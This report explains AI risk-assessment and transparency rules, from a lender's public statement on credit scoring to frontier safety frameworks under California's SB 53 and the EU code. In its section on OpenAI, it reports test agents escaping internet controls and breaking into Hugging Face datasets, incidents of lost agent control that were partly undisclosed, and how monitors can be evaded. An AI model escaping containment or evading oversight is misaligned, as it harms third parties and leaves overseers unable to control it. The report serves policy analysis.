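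A missing notice is also hard to interpret. Under the guidelines, a system generally does not count as high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. A Korean lender whose officers review every file could therefore conclude that it owes no notice. It would have to document that conclusion, but a reader who finds no notice on its website cannot tell whether the lender reached that conclusion or ignored the law. The EU handles this better because a developer that decides a listed system is not high-risk must still register it in the EU database, along with the exception it relies on and a short summary of its grounds.

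Annex VIII of the EU Act requires developers of high-risk systems to register each system in the EU database with its purpose, a concise description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available and, in most sectors, the electronic instructions for use. Those instructions must include the expected accuracy and known risks, so applicants could learn more from a vendor's entry than from the lender's own website. But the lender's current model may never appear in the database, because the vendor began selling it before the rules start to apply.

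Public bodies that use a high-risk system must also register. They enter their contact details, a link to the developer's entry, and summaries of their FRIA findings and of their DPIA, if they have done one. The same duty covers anyone acting on a public body's behalf, so the lender would have to register if it ran a loan scheme for an Irish public authority. A FRIA for the lender's own loans would not be made public. The annex sets no length or format for the summaries, so a town could probably write only "we found no significant risks". The completed template, with its reasoning, goes to the market surveillance authority.

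Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows that deployers enter only the first three items in the database's non-public section for police, migration and border systems. Officials with access to that section will therefore not find either summary there, though deployers have a separate duty to send the FRIA template to the authority.

Canadian departments publish the most. Their assessment results include the scores and the answers used to calculate them. The answers mostly record whether a safeguard exists, so a department can truthfully report that it tests for bias without saying what it found.

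California is at the other extreme. A business tells the state privacy agency how many risk assessments it has done and which categories of personal information they covered, and an executive attests to the filing. The first filings are due by 1 April 2028. The agency or the attorney general can demand a full assessment, and the business has 30 days to provide it. Applicants receive neither the filing nor the full assessment.

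### Choosing what to publish

The lender's assessment might run to forty pages, so the first step is to mark every fact that some reader would act on. An applicant who learns that the model handles irregular incomes badly can send a full year of payslips. A debt charity that learns the rate of wrong refusals in group B can advise its clients to ask for a review. Another lender that uses the same vendor can check its own refusals. The model's overall accuracy score may interest a statistician, but an applicant can do nothing with it, so it belongs further down the page or in a technical annex.

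The next step is to list each risk with the measure taken against it and the result. The figures for group B below come from the lender's estimates of how often it refuses people who would have repaid.

| Risk | Measure | Measured result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses too many creditworthy people in group B | The vendor removed the number of recent employers from the model | The rate fell from 34% to 24% | 1,560 people a year |
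| The same risk, just below the minimum score | Officers reread borderline refusals | The rate fell from 24% to 22% | 1,430 people a year |
| The website rejects photographs of payslips | The lender repaired the upload page | Not yet measured | Unknown |
| Officers misjudge irregular incomes | Training with practice files | Not yet measured | Unknown |

Staff often fill the third column with activity instead of results. "Officers reread 1,000 files" describes activity, and it would be true even if they had approved nobody. The result is that they approved 130 more creditworthy people. Where the lender has no result, it should publish "not yet measured". Omitting the row would hide a known risk, and listing the measure alone would suggest that it works.

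The lender should also report harm that a measure causes, such as the 60 extra defaults a year in group B after the vendor removed the employer variable.

The lender should report the remaining risk using the assessment's main measure, with the margin of error, and keep using that measure. If it reports the gap in wrong refusals this year and the ratio of approval rates next year, readers can't tell whether anything has improved. Printing last year's figure beside the new one makes a change of measure easy to spot.

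### What the lender may leave out

Some facts should stay out of the statement, but a general appeal to "confidentiality" is too broad to justify leaving them out. The lender should name the exemption it relies on, because each exemption covers different facts.

Under Colorado's text, a developer that withheld trade secrets, legally protected information or security details did not have to mention the omission. A deployer did have to tell the consumer, and its exemption did not include security risks. (A separate section preserved companies' ability to prevent fraud and protect their systems. A deployer could perhaps have used it to keep a fraud filter's settings secret, but would have had to prove that it applied.)

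The deployer's exemption also seems to have covered only disclosures to the public and to consumers, and the notice to the attorney general of discovered discrimination. It did not cover the policy and the assessment when the attorney general demanded them. The lender could label a passage in those documents as a trade secret, but the text gave it no right to remove the passage.

South Korea lets companies leave trade secrets out of the website notice. According to Baker Botts, the 2025 drafts limited this exemption to bona fide trade secrets. Broadly, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and that its owner has tried to keep secret. The weights that the vendor's model gives to each variable probably qualify. The lender's 22% rate of wrong refusals is a much weaker candidate, since a competitor could do little with it, and none of these exemptions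 lets a company withhold a figure because it is embarrassing.

A vendor may object to a lender publishing error rates for its model. Some software licences forbid customers to publish their own test results, and a lender that discovers such a clause while drafting its statement has little bargaining power left. It should secure the right to publish error rates when it buys the model.

Privacy law can also require the lender to omit information. If only six of its Irish applicants belong to a minority group, publishing that group's refusal rate could reveal whether a particular person was refused. The lender can combine the group with a larger one and say that it has done so.

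Whatever the exemption, the lender should remove as little as possible. For example, it can write that officers reread applications "just below our minimum score" and add that it has left out the exact range to prevent fraud. Deleting the whole sentence would also hide the safeguard from honest applicants.

### Dates and checks

The statement needs a date and the version of the model it describes. The lender should publish a new statement on the day it starts using a new version. It should keep the old ones online so that someone who was refused in March and complains in November can read the statement that applied in March.

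Before publication, the risk officer should attach to every sentence a record that supports it, such as a test report, a log or a page of the assessment. If no record supports a sentence, the lender should change the sentence or do the missing work. Checking a short statement this way takes an afternoon and helps protect the lender against a charge of deception.

Records can be wrong about daily practice, so someone who works with the system should also read the draft. A loan officer will know, for example, if nobody rereads borderline files during the summer holidays. The vendor should check the description of the model but should not be able to veto the lender's test results. It also helps to show the draft to five people the lender has refused and ask each what they would do next. If none of them mentions asking for a review, the instructions for requesting one are in the wrong place or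 too hard to follow.

South Korean deployers have another reason to check for copied text. Eichen reads the guidelines as requiring a deployer that adopts the developer's measures to add its own for the risks of its own use. The vendor's standard paragraph on fairness, for example, would not cover the lender's upload page.

### Two drafts

A vague statement might read as follows.

> We are committed to fair and responsible lending. We use advanced technology to support our experienced loan officers, who remain at the heart of our decisions. Our comprehensive risk management programme follows leading international standards, and we regularly test our systems for bias. We take our customers' concerns seriously and continually strengthen our safeguards. Please contact customer services with any questions.

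A usable public statement takes about 160 words. The example is invented, including the details of the review service. A real statement would name the vendor and the ethnic minority called group B here.

> A computer model from an outside vendor scores every application for a personal loan, using your income, debts and credit history. It sometimes refuses people who would have repaid. We estimate that, before any appeal, this happens to 22% of such people in group B, about 1,430 a year, and to 18% in other groups. Because our sample was small, the real gap could be anywhere from zero to eight points. The gap was 16 points before the vendor changed the model and our officers began rereading borderline refusals. The model is least reliable for irregular incomes, such as seasonal pay. If we refuse you, you can call 555-0100 within 60 days and an officer will reread your file. We ask for payslips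 for a full year. Last year 800 people asked for a rereading and we approved 190 of them. To prevent fraud, we do not disclose which scores lead to a rereading. Maria Keane, head of lending, is responsible for this system. This statement covers version 4 of the model and is dated 1 December 2026.

The vague version's one misleading claim is that loan officers are "at the heart of our decisions". In group B, they reread only about 1,000 of the model's 4,800 refusals. The claim about testing is probably true, but it would be true even if every test had found bias. The reference to international standards concerns only how the lender organises its work.

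The usable version gives different readers information they can act on. A farm worker refused by the lender learns whom to call, by when and with which documents, and that about one request in four succeeds. A charity can ask how the lender drew its sample, and a journalist can check next December whether the gap has narrowed.

Publishing a telephone number for refused applicants also commits the lender to handling their files. If 5,000 applicants call and each file takes fifteen minutes, the officers need 1,250 hours, or about eight months of one person's time. The lender has to set aside that time before it publishes the number.

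The short text would not satisfy Colorado's or South Korea's requirements by itself. The Colorado text would also have required the statement to cover the hiring tool and describe the lender's data in detail, and the Korean rules require it to describe the organisation behind the risk plan. These details can go below the short text on the same page, so applicants don't have to read through them first.

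The draft also leaves out why the board accepted the remaining gap. The lender could add that rereading another 1,000 files in group B would cost $10,000 a year and save about ten more people from a wrongful refusal, and that the board decided against it. No law in the table requires a private company to publish that sentence, and the lender's lawyers would probably delete it. Publishing it would let applicants see the choice the board made on their behalf, and a board that expects to publish its reasons may decide to pay for the extra reviews.

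## Publishing a safety framework for the most capable models

The lender can describe its credit-scoring model in precise terms because the model does one job. Its hiring tool is harder to describe if the vendor built it on another company's language model. People may also use that language model to draft school essays, summarise contracts and look for security holes in a hospital's network. The company that trained the model cannot list all its uses, so it cannot assess how each one affects people.

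Lawmakers have therefore given the developers of the most capable general-purpose models a different duty, which is to write a safety framework. This document explains how the developers find out whether a model could cause severe harm, what they do if it could, and who decides whether to release it. The frameworks cover harms on the scale of a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. They do not cover whether the language model underrates plasterers with gaps in their work history, which remains a matter for the hiring tool's vendor and the lender.

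### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The number of operations in a training run is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. If it were trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would need about 0.9 × 10^26 and fall outside the definition, even if better training methods made it equally capable.

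The main duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework and follow it. It has to cover catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

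- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them, applies mitigation measures, and reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, protection against model theft, incident response, internal governance, and the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. The developer must review the framework every year.

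The list of topics is long, but the developer supplies the content. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore comply by setting a very high threshold and explaining it clearly.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this choice. It argues that developers have most of the expertise and that detailed rules could soon be obsolete because the technology changes so fast, so the state lets companies design their own practices and checks their claims. (One author has since joined Anthropic, and another the state office that receives incident reports.) This argument depends on the state's checks, and the report says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

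When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model used only inside the company needs no such report, but the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment of internal use, normally every three months.

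A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

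### New York, the EU and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a revenue test replaced one based on computing, which reduced the number of companies with the heaviest duties. The largest remaining difference between the two laws is probably who supervises the companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services to make rules and enforce the act. The department could use these powers to add some of the detail that the statute lacks. Illinois has also enacted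 a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to assess and mitigate that risk. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must still show by other means that it meets Article 55.

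The code has stricter content requirements than SB 53. Signatories must define tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each new model, they send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. They must normally also use independent evaluators, whereas SB 53 only requires a developer to disclose the extent to which it used them.

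The public sees much less of the frameworks and model reports than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of them only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies with very large models to send the results of their risk management to the science ministry, but not to publish them. Article 32 covers systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet further criteria. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. A Korean lender, by contrast, would have to post the main points of its risk management plan for a loan-screening model, even if that model were far less powerful.

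| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice | South Korea, Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same group | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Companies with systems of at least 10^26 operations that meet further criteria |
| The public gets | The framework and a report on each released model, with redactions | Much the same | Summaries, where necessary | Nothing |
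| The authority gets | Summaries of risks from internal use | Disclosure filings | The full framework and model reports | The results of the risk work |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None in the article |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | 30 million won, after disobeying an order |

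The EU's maximum penalties are much larger than California's for large developers. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of €300 million, which the Commission has had the power to impose since August 2026. California's maximum for one violation is about €1 million, or 0.01% of that developer's turnover.

### One risk from threshold to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a developer applies such a document to the risk of cyberattacks. The April 2025 version, described here, was in force when SB 53 took effect. OpenAI applied it in February 2026 to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. By August 2026 the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

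OpenAI's framework sets a qualitative "High" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches it by removing an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. OpenAI designed its thresholds around severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI's thresholds could miss some of the risks the law covers.

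OpenAI tested whether the model could break into practice systems to find hidden text, exploit known flaws in web applications, and attack simulated networks in several steps. Doing well on all three kinds of test was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

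That was a cautious decision, and it is public. Outsiders can compare the published scores with those of earlier models, but they cannot repeat the exercises on networks that OpenAI built for itself. The framework also gives no score at which a model would definitely be rated High. If the next model scored five points higher and OpenAI rated it below High, a reader would have trouble showing that the rating was wrong.

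Because of the High rating, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran automated monitors on conversations, suspended suspicious accounts, and offered fuller access to security professionals who verified their identity. Outside researchers can test the refusals, but the monitors are much harder to check because only OpenAI sees the traffic. Out of 10,000 malicious requests, a monitor that misses 1% lets 100 through, and one that misses 20% lets 2,000 through. OpenAI can report how the monitors perform on test prompts, but real attackers may write quite different ones.

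An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, with oversight from a committee of the board. The public sees the outcome and a summary of the reasoning, but not the reports that the group read or whether any member disagreed. It therefore cannot tell whether everyone supported the decision or management forced it through.

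### An alleged breach and an attack outside the rules

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also led to the first prominent accusation under SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its "compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

The dispute was about whether the framework required a model rated High for cyber capability to have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developer. The Midas Project thought it did. OpenAI said these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. No penalty appears to have followed.

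Good faith may not be a complete defence in a case like this. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but not failures to follow the framework. It would be easier for the developer to change the framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop an inconvenient safeguard on the day of a release and explain why a month later.

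In a much more serious event in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

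OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. State officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Their position is understandable given the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred, and a data breach involves none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Hundreds of agents escaping a test environment arguably met that description, depending on whether they deceived OpenAI or only exploited a security flaw.

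The EU code has a category that fits better. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach linked to their model within five days, even if no one is hurt. It is less clear how this duty applies to a model that the company has not released in Europe.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed before passage, to models in training or evaluation. Constantin quotes OpenAI's proposed test for a serious incident, which is conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but not an agent that escaped its test environment and damaged only OpenAI's own systems, even though the same weakness might let the next agent go further.

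On 16 November, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

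If the figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents, and a reader could have learned little from the company's disclosures about how often its containment failed. This does not by itself prove deception, since OpenAI may have had no duty to publish the others and some may have been trivial. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation by both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalties would total only about $265,000, so the requested orders to change OpenAI's practices matter more.

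### How the frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria in four areas of risk management. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% (no evidence) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest on governing risk (49%) and treating it (41%).

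The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that matched the best company on every criterion. Suppose one company scored 60% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 20% and 50%. Each would average 35%, but a framework that matched the higher score on each criterion would reach 55%. The ceiling shows how much a company could improve using only practices that its competitors have already written down, so it is harder to dismiss as unrealistic than a score of 100%.

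The study's ranking of companies is less reliable than its finding that their frameworks are generally weak. It put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also rated Google DeepMind higher. Other ratings include indicators such as published safety research, so a company with a good framework but little research can do well in one comparison and badly in another. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also had a possible conflict of interest because it had helped write the framework of one of the companies, G42.

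A low score means the document says little, but the company may do more than it describes. The study assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk but does not show it. It also predates SB 53's first year in force, so it does not show whether the legal duty has improved the documents. The duty alone might not improve them, because a framework that vaguely described the company's approach to every topic in the act could score poorly in the study and still be hard to challenge in court.

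### What developers withhold

Some of the developers' reasons for withholding detail are strong. A published test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could show an attacker which steps are difficult and which questions the model answers. If test questions are public, later models may learn the answers in training, which would make their scores unreliable. Someone who knows exactly what triggers a monitor can rephrase a request to avoid detection.

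Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing a safety framework than it is in xAI's suit over training data, because a framework does not have to reveal datasets. Details of how a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may have some commercial value, but they are also the details that would benefit the public most if rivals copied them.

A developer can also keep its biological test questions secret and still publish the number of questions, the score that would have stopped the release, the model's score and whether an outside evaluator agreed. Those details would not help anyone build a weapon, and neither would the number of times agents escaped from a test environment.

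SB 53's rule on redactions partly addresses this, because readers at least learn that something is missing and why. But it applies only to what the developer wrote. OpenAI would have had to describe and justify blacking out a paragraph on the failure rate of its monitors, but not its decision never to write one. Prescribed figures would close that gap but reduce the flexibility that Singer and colleagues value.

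Developers can also give sensitive details to the authorities in confidence, as they do under the EU code. California routinely gets only summaries, so it may have to demand the rest after something has gone wrong, which can be slow. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes the attorney general's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas about the summer's incidents with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

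## Checking whether the work was done and whether it helps

Once a regulator has a company's documents, it can check whether the company did what the law requires, whether it did the work well, and whether the work prevented harm. Each check needs different evidence. For example, the lender could submit its assessment on time but copy it from the vendor's brochure. It could also skip the assessment and still help hundreds of applicants by fixing the web page that rejects their payslips. Researchers and auditors know the most about compliance, because counting documents is easier than judging them, and the least about whether the work prevents harm.

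### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, has been in force since July 2023. It requires employers to have the tool audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) was an early check on whether employers had posted audits and notices to candidates. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

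That is less than 5%, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. If its recruiters treat the ranking as one factor among several, the rules don't apply, and outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that ignores the law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) still gives this discretion as a reason for the law's limited effect.

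In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. One company may account for several of them, so it is unclear how many companies were at fault.

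Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 employers came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted audits. The sample therefore includes only employers that had visibly tried to comply and leaves out those without posted audits, which made up most of the 2024 study.

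The department mostly waits for complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department told the Comptroller that its resources were limited, which may well be true, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That last claim is weak, because a hotline that fails to pass on most calls would produce few complaints however many employers broke the law.

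The department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found. An employer that posts nothing still faces little risk of enforcement unless a candidate realizes that a tool was used and their complaint call reaches the department.

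### Government departments in Canada and the United States

*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that Canadian federal departments have had to publish their assessments since 2020, and to publish them before a system's launch since 2023. Few have appeared. The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 in 2024. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, counted 22 by August of that year, nearly half of them about the immigration department.

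Those numbers are small compared with the 409 entries in the government's first register of its AI systems, released in November 2025. The entries came from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that few mentioned a completed assessment. It also cites a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about twelve, had a public assessment.

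The compliance rate should be calculated from the number of systems that needed an assessment, which is neither 409 nor 303. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duty applies to systems that take part in administrative decisions, and many entries are tools for transcribing meetings or searching documents. Only 39% of the registered systems, about 160, were in production. If a quarter of those help to make administrative decisions, 40 needed an assessment, and the 22 published assessments would mean a compliance rate of 55%. If half do, the rate falls to about 28%. The counts also come from different years, and existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026). Departments have probably published more assessments since, but the true rate is unknown.

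The register also doesn't show which systems matter. About 86% are for government employees, but these aren't necessarily harmless. One is the border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other entry. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the register about how officers review its flags. They also could not find Chinook, a tool immigration officers use to process visa applications, under that name.

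The deadline that US memorandum M-25-21 set for high-impact AI passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop reporters asked 28 federal agencies what they had done and read the agencies' posted inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, some of which help with reading colonoscopies and breast exams. NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify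 to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching.

Some agencies reduced their duties by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, both Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These decisions may be correct, since a general writing assistant need not affect anyone's rights. But an agency that reclassifies a use in the month of the deadline should give a written reason, especially since agencies differ in how carefully they decide what is high-impact, as FedScoop had reported earlier.

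Agencies can't easily blame a lack of time, because the previous administration had asked for similar practices in March 2024. Even the good results are self-reported. The 90 uses have nine fields each, or 810 entries in total, and a completed field shows only that someone entered text.

### Whether the audits and assessments are any good

New York's bias audits can be poor even when the employer follows the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city lets each auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits done under the law and found problems with the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio, which compares selection rates in the same way as the four-fifths rule. Both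 work for Eticas, a company that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in finding problems, but other researchers have found them too.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* describes one that is easy to reproduce. The city's guidance lets a vendor hand the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge everything before calculating the ratio. Suppose a tool selects people to interview for two jobs:

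| Job | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Loan officer | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Both together | 220 of 600 (37%) | 230 of 600 (38%) |

The merged figures show almost perfect equality, even though a woman applying to be a loan officer is half as likely as a man to get an interview. If the lender's hiring vendor supplied an audit of this kind, it might also cover mostly other companies' applicants.

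The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced a much larger body of published risk reports. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to assess the "systemic" risks of their services every year. These risks include illegal content and damage to fundamental rights or elections. The companies must also reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit, and publish reports on all of this. Each report covers a whole platform rather than one decision system, but it must serve the same purpose as the lender's public statement. Nineteen platforms and search engines published the first set in November 2024. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the set ran to thousands of pages and few non-experts read it.

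Reviewers repeatedly criticize the platforms for listing measures without showing whether they work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first reports and audits were vague about the data, metrics and methods behind claims of effectiveness, and contained too little about how platform design creates risk. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* reports that civil society groups made both criticisms of the first round.

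Practice did not obviously improve. *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (ECNL, 2026) reviewed the reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube published between 2023 and 2025. After three rounds, ECNL was still asking for information to support the platforms' claims, and for an account of what outside groups had told them and how it shaped their response. Liberties and EPD, two European groups that work on civil liberties and democracy, compared how the first two sets of reports covered threats to elections and public debate. Arning's summary of their joint paper reports "no meaningful evolution".

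Numerical scores are rarer. What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* rated how the reports dealt with the risks of letting people earn money from their posts. LinkedIn got 1 point out of 20, and X got the highest score, 7. These scores cover only one topic, so X could do badly on another. A fair overall ranking would be difficult because regulators have not prescribed a method. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined eight platforms' reports and found that each took its own approach, except Facebook and Instagram, which belong to the same company.

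Most of these reviewers campaign for stricter regulation, and they are less independent of one another than they appear. ECNL belongs to both EDRi and the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, which produced the *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025). The platforms may also leave confidential material out of their published reports, so the European Commission may have seen better evidence. Still, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a university body, reached much the same conclusion about mitigation. A platform could also easily refute the criticism by publishing figures from before and after it introduced a single mitigation measure.

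Official reviewers have so far mainly collected information on risks and measures. In July, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, published its second yearly overview of the most prominent risks and measures. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first overview, argues that the Board needs to examine the platforms' assessments critically and use the work of academics and civil society.

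An auditor with legal powers can see more than the public can. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the province's purchase of AI scribes, which write up doctors' notes from recorded conversations. Five of the twenty approved vendors had not submitted the threat and privacy assessments that the bidding rules required. Evaluators had also found errors in the notes from most of the approved systems, including invented information. Readers could not have learned any of this from the province's published principles, which call for AI to be "reliable and valid".

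### Whether assessments prevent harm

To show that an assessment prevented harm, a researcher has to know what would have happened without it. Suppose the lender reports that it now wrongly refuses 780 fewer people in group B each year. If the vendor was going to remove the employer variable for all its customers anyway, the assessment helped only the 130 people whom officers approved on rereading.

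The evidence is thin and consists mostly of single cases. The best known is Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists among 39 employment cases as one that ended after an internal audit. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", and that the company edited it but could not rule out other forms of discrimination. The case shows that testing can lead a company to abandon a system. It is weaker evidence for a legal duty, since Amazon acted voluntarily and the public heard about it from journalists.

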